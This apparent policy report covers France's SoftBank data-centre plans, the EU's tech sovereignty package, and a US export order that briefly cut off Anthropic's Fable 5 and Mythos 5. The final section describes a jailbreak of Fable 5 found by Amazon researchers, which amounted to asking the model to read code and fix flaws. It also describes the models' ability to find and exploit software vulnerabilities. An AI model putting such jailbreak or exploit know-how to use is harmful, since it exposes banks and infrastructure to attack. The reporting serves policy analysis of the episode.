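- At full power: 3.1 GW × 8,760 hours = 27.2 terawatt-hours (TWh).
- At 80 percent: 27.2 × 0.8 = 21.7 TWh a year.
- Against French output of about 540 TWh, roughly the 2024 level: 21.7 ÷ 540 = 4 percent.

The same calculation for the full 5 GW gives 35 TWh a year, or 6.5 percent of French output. If the sites averaged 60 percent of their maximum power, the 3.1 GW first phase would need 3 percent. If the 3.1 GW covers only the computers, cooling would raise that share.

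France can supply this much. It exported about 89 TWh more than it imported in 2024, and the first phase would use around a quarter of that. Business France expects output to grow by 2 percent a year, so two years of growth would also cover it. But SoftBank is one developer among many, and Business France also mentions 15 GW of grid capacity secured for data centres. If developers built enough data centres to use all that capacity and ran them at the same rate, they would need 105 TWh, more than the 2024 surplus.

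### What France offers investors

Macron's main selling point is nuclear power. France has 57 reactors and more than 95 percent of its electricity is low-carbon, which matters to technology companies with climate targets. Son said that France could turn its electricity into intelligence and export that.

Getting connected to the supply is harder. The Paris think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) estimated in February of that year that setting up a data centre in France took at least five years, because of paperwork and the wait for a grid connection. In the most crowded parts of the Paris region, the connection alone can take nine years, longer than permitting and construction, according to *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (Loupia, 2026). The queue includes "phantom" projects, for which developers have reserved power they may never use. The grid operator,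 RTE, and the energy regulator have responded with what Marquet calls a "use it or lose it" rule.

RTE has a fast track that cuts the wait to three or four years for sites of more than 400 MW where the high-voltage network is strong enough. The government chose the first five sites: Bosquel, with an initial 1,000 MW, and Escaudain, Fouju, Montereau and the port of Dunkirk, with 700 MW each. Campus IA signed the first agreement, for Fouju, on 26 January 2026. Even if SoftBank gets all the capacity set aside at Bosquel and Dunkirk, it would have only 2.1 GW including Bouchain's 400 MW, a gigawatt less than its first phase needs.

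The government has also identified 63 sites with enough land, a possible grid connection and, in its judgement, local acceptance. A task force of civil servants, the investment agency and RTE helps 56 companies through the process.

Data centre permits became easier to get just before the Versailles event. Article 35 of the law of 26 May 2026 on simplifying economic life, published the next day, changed the procedure (Gossement, 2026, *Centres de données (data centers)*). Large data centres can now qualify as a "project of major national interest", a status Parliament created for factories in 2023. The state can then change the local planning documents itself and, if the local authority agrees, issue the building permit. The project can also get priority for a grid connection and exemptions from the rules on protected species.

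The tax offer is more general. Since 2017 France has cut corporate tax from 33 to 25 percent and production taxes by €10 billion a year. It refunds 30 percent of research spending through a tax credit. Its green industry credit covers factories for products such as batteries and wind turbines, but not data centres.

### How much France has built

Business France reported on 1 June that 11 of the 13 companies that made data-centre pledges in 2025 had secured at least one site. Its report gives two totals for secured power, 6 GW in one chapter and 15 GW in another, without explaining the difference. The larger figure may include newer projects. For both totals, "secured" means that a developer has a claim on grid capacity, and that claim can lapse.

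Far less data-centre capacity is operating than has been announced. ActuIA found no public record by 1 June that Brookfield had started building the sites it promised in February 2025. Data4 has since confirmed the Escaudain campus, where four data centres are planned over several years. Business France describes the Fouju site as under construction.

Nebius has moved fastest. It is converting a former Bridgestone tyre factory at Béthune into a data centre less than a tenth the size of SoftBank's first phase. *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026) reports that, in October, the company planned to open the site at the end of 2026 and reach full capacity in 2027.

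Older pledges have progressed further. ActuIA considers the projects for which Amazon and Microsoft promised several billion euros in 2024 to be largely under construction or in operation. But *Microsoft obtient le feu vert pour la construction d'un data center* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported that Microsoft got clearance for its site near Mulhouse, in Alsace, only in August 2026. That was more than two years after the company announced it, and some residents still object. To deliver the 3.1 GW it promised by 2031, SoftBank would have to move much faster, at three sites at once.

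### SoftBank since June

The clearest step forward came on 10 November, when 东方财富网's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), a one-sentence item on a Chinese financial website, reported that SoftBank had obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project in France. The item does not give the project's location or specify whether the status concerns the grid or the permits. The 1.3 GW figure does not match the capacity SoftBank and EDF gave in May for any of the three sites. If the report is right, about 40 percent of the first phase has priority treatment.

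Worse news about SoftBank's finances came three days later. The company had lost $7.1 billion in a quarter, more than half of it on power-generation equipment, according to Begeek's *Le boom de l'IA piège SoftBank dans un investissement colossal* (2026). About two years earlier, it had begun paying deposits on gas turbines to power AI data centres. The French sites will use grid electricity, so SoftBank should avoid repeating that mistake there, but the loss leaves it with less money to invest before lenders contribute.

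Opposition has also grown. In June, Boursorama's *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires* (2026) found some local people welcoming the giant sites and others opposing them. By September, local groups and environmental organisations were trying to coordinate nationally and had picked SoftBank's project as their symbolic target, according to La Lettre's *La fronde anti-data centers s'organise en France pour peser dans le débat* (2026). The industry's lobby, France Datacenter, was already organised.

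Jobs are one reason for the division. *Data centers* (Montor, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Trendeo that €67 billion of data-centre investment in 2025 came with only 2,800 jobs, or about €24 million per job. SoftBank's first phase would need 8,600 people to build it and 900 to run it, which is €50 million of investment per permanent job, although the Dunkirk factories would add 350 more jobs.

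### Foreign money and French sovereignty

Macron brought these pledges to Évian as proof that France could become Europe's centre for AI. He said the projects would make France "by far the leading country hosting data centres" in Europe. On the summit's first day, Stanciuc, following a Bloomberg analysis, objected that the plan depended largely on money and infrastructure that Macron did not control. The investors are mostly Japanese, Canadian and Emirati, an American company designs the leading chips, and the hyperscalers that Son expects as customers are mostly American.

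In France, the Fouju project has drawn the sharpest criticism. In a written question, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, put MGX's contribution at €50 billion and raised concerns about ownership and digital sovereignty. The deputy also accused the government of wanting to use the new permit rules to rush the project through.

The government replies that Europe lacks computing capacity and that foreign investors are supplying it on French soil, with French electricity and French suppliers. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, said SoftBank's investment "contributes to our goal of digital sovereignty" and pointed to the roles of EDF and Schneider Electric. Macron has also backed Mistral as a French developer of models. The government's reply is reasonable but incomplete, because it equates sovereignty with where the computers are. Control also depends on who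 owns the buildings, chips, models and data.

SoftBank and its partners will own most of the buildings, but French law will still apply to the buildings, and nobody can move them abroad. At Bouchain, SoftBank will build on EDF land under a type of lease that normally gives the landowner the buildings when it expires.

The chips may belong to someone else. Their owner decides what runs on them but depends on the designer, usually Nvidia, for replacements. The US government can block those sales with export controls.

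A company that rents computing power usually brings its own models and controls them wherever the servers are. Its customers own the data they send, but the server operator holds it, and if the operator is foreign, its home government may be able to demand that data. SAP, the German software company, is planning three sites in the Paris region for early 2027 and wants them certified under SecNumCloud, a French security standard meant to protect data against such demands.

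The US order of 12 June came eleven days after the Versailles event. It applied to the Fable 5 model itself, so a data centre in Dunkirk could not have kept the model available even if the centre and its chips had been French-owned.

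## Europe's dependence on American AI and its plans to reduce it

European companies that use AI rely on chips, data centres, cloud services and models. American firms lead in all four, though by different margins. The best figures are in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), published on 3 June with a bill meant to reduce the dependence. The Commission had a reason to stress the problem, but its market data come largely from outside consultants.

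### Chips and data centres

The EU relies on other countries to design and manufacture advanced chips, according to Digital Watch's *The EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power*. Factories in Taiwan make most of the AI chips that Nvidia and its American rivals design. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that Nvidia's suppliers need to print the smallest circuits. That gives Europe some bargaining power, but it does not supply the chips Europe needs to run AI models, and ASML's biggest customers are in Asia.

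The EU has 20 percent of the world's data-centre capacity and the United States has 42 percent, although their economies are similar in size. The Commission expected the EU to have 12.4 GW of capacity installed in 2025, almost 3 GW short of demand. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland account for 65 percent of the market. Average asking prices in Europe for small, 100-kilowatt leases have risen by 51 percent since 2022. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2025, and Dublin has in effect stopped accepting new ones for fear of overloading the grid.

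Data centres in Europe may still serve American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease new space before it opens, and the European Commission expects them to account for 65 percent of European data-centre demand by 2028.

### Cloud computing

The same three companies hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each.

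The Commission attributes this partly to American public spending. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a $600 million cloud contract, and other federal agencies followed with contracts worth billions. The companies used that income to build up their services and brought them to Europe just as demand there was starting. They can now outspend any European rival. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025, more than 20 times what the French provider OVHcloud invested in its whole financial year.

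Amazon also offers a wider range of cloud services than OVHcloud, about 200 compared with about 80. The Commission considers the European services as good as the American ones, but a customer who wants the full range from European suppliers has to combine several of them and make their products work together.

Leaving an American provider is also expensive. Providers charge for moving data out and use their own formats, and the customer has to retrain its staff on new tools. The EU's Data Act, an earlier law, gives customers a right to switch, which helps with the charges and formats but not the retraining.

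### Models and business use

Figures for AI models are less reliable. The National reported in August that between 70 and 80 percent of Europeans use American AI models, but it gave no source and did not say whether this meant all Europeans or only those who use AI. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for the view that the United States and China dominate AI.

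Europe has its own AI developers. Chan listed Mistral of France, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy and Synthesia of Britain among the smaller companies due at the Évian lunch. Politicians mention Mistral most. According to *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026), critics elsewhere in the EU think one national champion is not enough to build on. Germany's Aleph Alpha is no longer purely European, since the Canadian company Cohere bought it this year.

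Europe does better at using AI than at making it. Von der Leyen told French employers in August that European businesses were adopting AI at a similar pace to their American competitors. The impact assessment is much less favourable, reporting that only 13.5 percent of EU enterprises use AI, but its data are old for such a fast-moving market. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that firms in the media, energy, electronics, pharmaceutical and defence industries now use AI. The Commission sees an opportunity for European suppliers to make specialised products for such industries, where being close to the customer helps. Until they take that opportunity, faster adoption will mostly mean more use of American models.

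### The Tech Sovereignty package

The European Commission presented its response on 3 June, nine days before the US order against Anthropic. In the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), von der Leyen said Europe could not afford to rely on outsiders for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids. The package has four parts, and only the first two would become law.

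| Part | Who would have to act | Investment target | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI Development Act | National governments, public buyers, cloud providers | €200bn for data centres by 2036; €100bn for cloud, AI and gigafactories | Bill |
| Chips Act 2.0 | National governments, permit authorities, chipmakers | €120bn | Bill |
| Open Source Strategy | The Commission and public administrations | €2bn over seven years | Policy document |
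| Roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy | The Commission, governments and energy companies | No headline figure | Policy document |

The EU does not have this money. *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), a note from the European think tank Open Future, describes the sums as mostly "mobilisation targets", meaning the Commission hopes a smaller amount of public money will attract private investors. The public money would come mainly from a proposed European Competitiveness Fund in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, so little of it can arrive before 2028.

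The open source strategy promotes software whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, as an alternative to American office and cloud products. The energy roadmap covers the electricity supply that the data-centre targets require.

### The cloud and AI bill: more data centres

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, sets a goal of tripling EU data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which means adding about 25 GW to the initial 12.4 GW. SoftBank's French plan would supply a fifth of that addition if the company built the full 5 GW. The €200 billion target works out to €8 billion per gigawatt, close to the cost per gigawatt of the Data4 and Orange projects in France, so it probably excludes the cost of chips.

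National governments would carry out most of the law. Each would have to adopt a cloud and AI strategy within a year of it taking effect. Governments adding data centres would also designate "acceleration zones", where developers would deal with a single office and get permits faster. The Commission could give individual data centres strategic status and recognise frontier AI projects, which would then get help obtaining computing time.

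Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, welcomes the bill but fears that the zones will favour a few large companies, because these can raise money faster than smaller ones. The leasing figures support this. If the three American cloud companies rent most of the new space, the EU could triple its capacity and still be as dependent on them as before.

### The cloud and AI bill: procurement preferences

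CADA would also change what public bodies buy. It would grade cloud services on four "assurance levels" by how well they are protected from foreign control. Digital Watch summarises the requirements, and the bill sets out who checks them.

| Level | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider stores and processes data in the EU | The provider itself |
| 2 | Independence from non-EU countries and an open account of the software supply chain | An outside auditor |
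| 3 | EU ownership and control, with further conditions such as staff citizenship | An outside auditor |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | An outside auditor |

Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1. Governments would also assess which of their activities matter to public order, and for those they could use only level 2, 3 or 4. Disaster response is one likely example. Private companies in critical sectors such as energy could choose to carry out similar assessments.

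Public buyers would also have to give credit for value added in the EU when comparing bids for cloud services and AI systems. The Commission could buy on behalf of many authorities at once, which would give smaller European providers a chance at larger contracts.

American companies could still compete. An American provider with data centres in Europe should be able to reach level 1. The Commission could also recognise a non-EU country, which would allow that country's companies to qualify for level 3. The bill therefore leaves room for the "trusted partners" von der Leyen spoke of at Évian.

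The assurance levels cover cloud services but not AI models, so even a ministry using a level 4 cloud could lose access to an American model under an order like that of 12 June.

*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objections to the bill from CCIA, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), a report written with Zuzanna Warso for Open Future, argues instead that the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because the stricter levels apply only where an activity helps to preserve "public order", a narrow legal test. Open Future's criticism looks better founded, since most public bodies could keep buying from the same American companies at level 1.

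The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have equal say over the bill. Parliament debated the package on 16 June, during the summit, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. Parliament presented a report on CADA on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, EPRS still listed the bill as legislation in progress. The first Chips Act took about two years from proposal to adoption. At that pace, CADA would become law in mid-2028.

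### The chips bill

The Chips Act 2.0 would revise a law of 2023 which, by Digital Watch's account, has brought in more than €52 billion of public and private investment and created an estimated 46,000 jobs. It has not given Europe an advanced AI chip industry. The new bill would do several things to help:

- Authorities would have at most 12 months to decide on permits for chip projects, a limit that Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026) also picks out.
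- Governments could subsidise "first-of-a-kind" plants, meaning types of factory that the EU does not yet have.
- The EU would set "grand challenges" to develop strategically important chips, including AI processors.
- A platform for companies would help them see shortages coming in the supply chain.

The Commission wants the two bills to support each other by having new European data centres buy European chips, but the timing makes this difficult. Parliament and the Council are negotiating the chips bill separately, and if they took two years again, it would pass in 2028. A company would then need up to a year to get permits and several more to build a factory. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity by then, so most of the new sites would open with imported chips.

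### The gigafactories

AI gigafactories are further along because the law allowing public support for them, Regulation 2026/150, is already in force. The EU adopted it at the beginning of 2026. On 1 June the board of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, agreed in principle to go ahead. The Commission opened bidding for up to seven sites at the end of July, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported.

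The EU has opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories, with planned funding of about €30 billion. Just over €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states, and the EU expects €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts the EU's own share at €5 billion and mentions a French contribution of €100 million. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened.

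The Commission estimates that each gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion, so seven would cost at least €28–35 billion. That is less than the €45 billion first phase of SoftBank's French plan. According to The National, the five largest American companies were expected to invest $450 billion in AI in 2026 alone. The gigafactory programme would spend about $35 billion, or 8 percent of that, over several years.

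Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) questions whether the gigafactories will make Europe more independent. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". An operator that has to cover its costs will want to rent to any paying customer, European or not, and to install the chips its customers expect. Stan notes that those chips will still be American. The gigafactories could still help a company like Mistral, which has warned that a lack of data-centre capacity could hold back European AI.

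### What governments are doing themselves

Some governments have started to replace American products. France is requiring its civil servants to give up Zoom and Microsoft Teams for Visio, a French video-conferencing system based on open source software. Finland has postponed moving its election management system to Amazon's cloud, and the Dutch parliament has called on its government to rely less on American cloud services.

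Video-call software is an easy first thing to replace, because many products work about equally well and a civil servant can learn a new one in an afternoon. Replacing a cloud provider can take years, and there may be no European frontier model as good as the American ones.

On 4 June, Canada published a national AI strategy that combines public investment in computing infrastructure with closer international alliances. Chan described a plan to help "middle powers", countries with money and expertise but without the weight of the United States or China, develop an alternative to the big AI companies. Earlier in the year, Canada had formed a Sovereign Tech Alliance with Germany, which Scott links to Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha. On his way to Évian, Carney said the Anthropic episode showed the need to "build out and diversify".

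The EU was making similar arrangements. It announced closer cooperation on AI with South Korea on 10 June, and the next day Virkkunen signed a digital partnership in Brazil.

Training a frontier model costs about the same whether it serves 40 million people or 400 million, so countries that pooled their money to build one would each pay less. But they would have to agree on whose companies to support, and Canada and France each have a national champion to promote.

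### Is independence worth the price?

The United States wanted its allies to buy more American AI. Before the summit, Scott described its policy as exporting an "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data centres, cloud services and software sold together, often with public financing. The impact assessment says only American providers can supply these packages. EPRS also describes growing American pressure on the EU to loosen its digital rules.

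The industry complained that CADA is discriminatory. The Commission's impact assessment points out that the United States also restricts what its government can buy, since federal agencies may use only cloud services that have passed a security review called FedRAMP. The comparison is weaker for level 3 of CADA, which tests ownership, because an American company cannot change its ownership by improving its product. Foreign companies can pass FedRAMP's security review, as the German company SAP has done with three products. The complaint therefore has some merit at level 3, but not at level 1.

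The plans also face an economic objection. Europe is years behind in cloud computing and frontier models, so its customers could pay more for weaker services. A bank that gave up the best American model for a weaker one would be at a disadvantage against banks that kept it. Switching also costs money. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, told officials to include the cost of moving data and software in their main table of costs and benefits because it affected the total. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) concludes that the benefits outweigh the costs and that most of the costs are one-off.

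The Commission cites one study that found European providers charging five to ten times less than American ones for computing resources. The saving on whole systems must be much smaller once customers have paid to switch and to combine services from several firms, or they would surely have moved already. Dependence on American companies can also raise prices. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one computer do the work of several, users reported price increases of 800 to 1,500 percent and had few European alternatives.

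The Commission also cites an estimate by the consultancy Astères that European purchases of cloud software add €264 billion a year to the American economy. The Commission expects the whole European cloud market to be worth only about €200 billion in 2028, so the estimate must include much more than sales. It is therefore of little use for judging how much European firms could win back.

Security is a better reason to pay for independence. The Commission's main example is the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to a service after the United States imposed sanctions on him. It also mentions the planned American takeover of Solvinity, a Dutch company whose cloud supports the system that 16.5 million people use to prove their identity to the tax office and other public bodies. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could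 not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities.

In August Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, called this risk a "kill switch", a power to restrict or cut off access to coerce or punish. He thought Europe could still catch up. Laurent Solly, who runs an AI start-up in Paris, complained at the same event that Europeans had known about the problem for years but had not made any decisions.

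Paying more for a European cloud service is like buying insurance against losing an American one. Suppose a hospital pays €1 million a year for an American service, a European one would cost €1.2 million, and suddenly losing the service would cost €10 million. The extra €200,000 is worth paying if the chance of a cut-off is above 2 percent a year. It would never be worth paying for an office that could manage without the service for a week and would lose only €100,000.

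This supports CADA's approach of setting stricter requirements for the most critical services, even if the bill defines those services too narrowly. It also suggests a cheaper option for frontier models, where the European substitute is weaker. A public body can use an American model daily and keep a European one installed on its own machines, tested and ready in case the American one becomes unavailable.

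## The US order of 12 June that cut off Anthropic's models

On 2 June, ten days before the US government cut off Anthropic's models, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a voluntary approach to advanced AI. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about protecting government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities from hackers. Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave several departments until 1 August to design a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

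The departments also had to design the US voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

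The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might have to wait longer. A leaked draft that Trump chose not to sign allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the section still creates what a licensing regime would need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. The disclaimer also applies only to section 3, so officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

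### What the order demanded

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, seven weeks before the framework's deadline. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had nevertheless tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to release the model (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Officials and Anthropic disagree about what followed. The administration says Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also resisted requests to withdraw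 Fable 5 voluntarily.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter signed by its secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department uses such letters to tell an individual company, in private, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Officials have often sent them to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). But this letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying.

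Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An existing export regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before.

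The order formally imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans while it applied, but the order took effect at once, and the company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Checking passports would not have been enough, because the regulations do not count foreigners who are lawful US residents as foreign persons. Anthropic put Fable 5's reach at hundreds of millions of people. Among 200 million users, for example, a check that was right 99.9 percent of the time would still misjudge 200,000, and each foreign person it let through could have been an offence.

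Mythos 5 had far fewer users, so a list of approved organisations could have worked for that model. The government adopted one two weeks later.

### Why the models worried banks

Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Some of these flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so a jailbreak that removed them would have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

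A security team that finds a flaw first can have it repaired before anyone attacks. But attackers can compare the software before and after the repair, called a patch, to work out what was wrong and break into any organisation that has not yet installed it. An AI model speeds up both the search for flaws and the attack, which leaves less time to install patches.

Banks are especially exposed because they depend on each other and on the same technology suppliers. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called AI hacking her most immediate concern about the financial system's stability. She wanted authorities to treat it as more likely that several firms would fail at once. Rushing out patches can also cause failures, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Breeden asked whether banks might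 need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during an attack.

She also said that open models, which anyone can download, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that users can break the open models' safeguards. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 could keep such abilities from foreign attackers for some months at most, though foreign defenders lost them immediately. The EU had gained access to Mythos earlier in June after weeks of talks, according to *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US ‘national security’ order* (2026).

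### The government's case and Anthropic's objection

The government gave little public explanation for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models, but did not explain what those services might do with them. Mayer Brown thinks the concern has a factual basis, given earlier press reports on the models' offensive abilities, but knows of no precedent for applying these rules to every foreigner in the world.

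Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall. In its statement of 12 June, it described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration it saw were few, simple and already known. The company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

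Over the next two weeks the company tested the claim. Older and less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had already backed the company in an open letter on 14 June.

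Anthropic was testing its own defence, but the results are specific enough for others to check, and they make this particular jailbreak look like a poor reason for a worldwide shutdown. They are less useful for judging future jailbreaks. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, although nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. The government could reasonably want a way to act quickly if that happened, but the evidence was the weak point in its case for acting on 12 June.

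Some critics thought the real motive was political. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump had called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company" (Fortune, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were not very frightened of the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against this, or at least against it as the whole explanation.

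### Is using a model an export?

The order also had a legal problem. Foreign users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, not the model. The Commerce Department had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

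Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one reply the department might make, that access could amount to handing over the technology because users can copy some of a model's abilities. They can do this through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the rules on deemed exports leave out the finished form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export.

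The essay also reports a theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that an individual answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop some other controlled product. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any such product.

Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the members understood the 2018 Act to require. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

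Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to annul the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which makes it less likely that a court will decide whether the order was lawful. The legal case against the order looks strong, but it did little to help customers during the shutdown because Anthropic chose to comply at once.

### Reactions in Europe and Canada

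European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that such models helped with cyber-defence but also raised serious security concerns, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. He objected to how the United States had treated its partners, saying that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory" against them because the risk was a "shared challenge", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

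The order's timing made it worse for Brussels. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," Regnier told Euronews. On the summit's first evening, allied representatives raised the idea of a trusted partners scheme with Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

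French politicians talked more about independence. Sébastien Lecornu, the prime minister, wrote on social media that France "must have its own tools" and could not rely on foreign powers' tools. *Trump’s AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit* quotes his post alongside news of German agencies turning away from the American data company Palantir, so his complaint was probably about more than Anthropic. The deputy Paul Midy asked the government how the French would feel if their nuclear deterrent or Rafale fighter jets depended on a decision by Trump, according to the Assemblée nationale's official record of the question, *Accès à Fable 5*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

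Canada's Mark Carney, a former central banker, was milder. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he told reporters in Ireland on 14 June, as quoted in Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). He said the mistake would be to accept the situation and not diversify. According to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, he saw a weakness in the whole system because too many people relied on a few models. A country could address that weakness by buying from several foreign suppliers, but Lecornu's concern about foreign control would require it to build its own models.

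Zach Meyers, director of research at the Brussels think tank CERRE, told Chan that countries cut off from advanced AI could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position". He described a general anxiety in Europe about relying on others for strategic infrastructure and a wish to do something about it, "whatever that is".

### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after the order. The models returned in stages.

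| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | A small number of vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Government clears more than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Available worldwide again | A set of US organisations, with others awaiting approval |

Lutnick set the conditions for the first stage in a second letter, dated 26 June. It let organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

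Bove wrote that both models were again available to their users, but Anthropic said it was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for the other American and international members of Project Glasswing. Foreign security teams therefore waited longest for the model best suited to their work.

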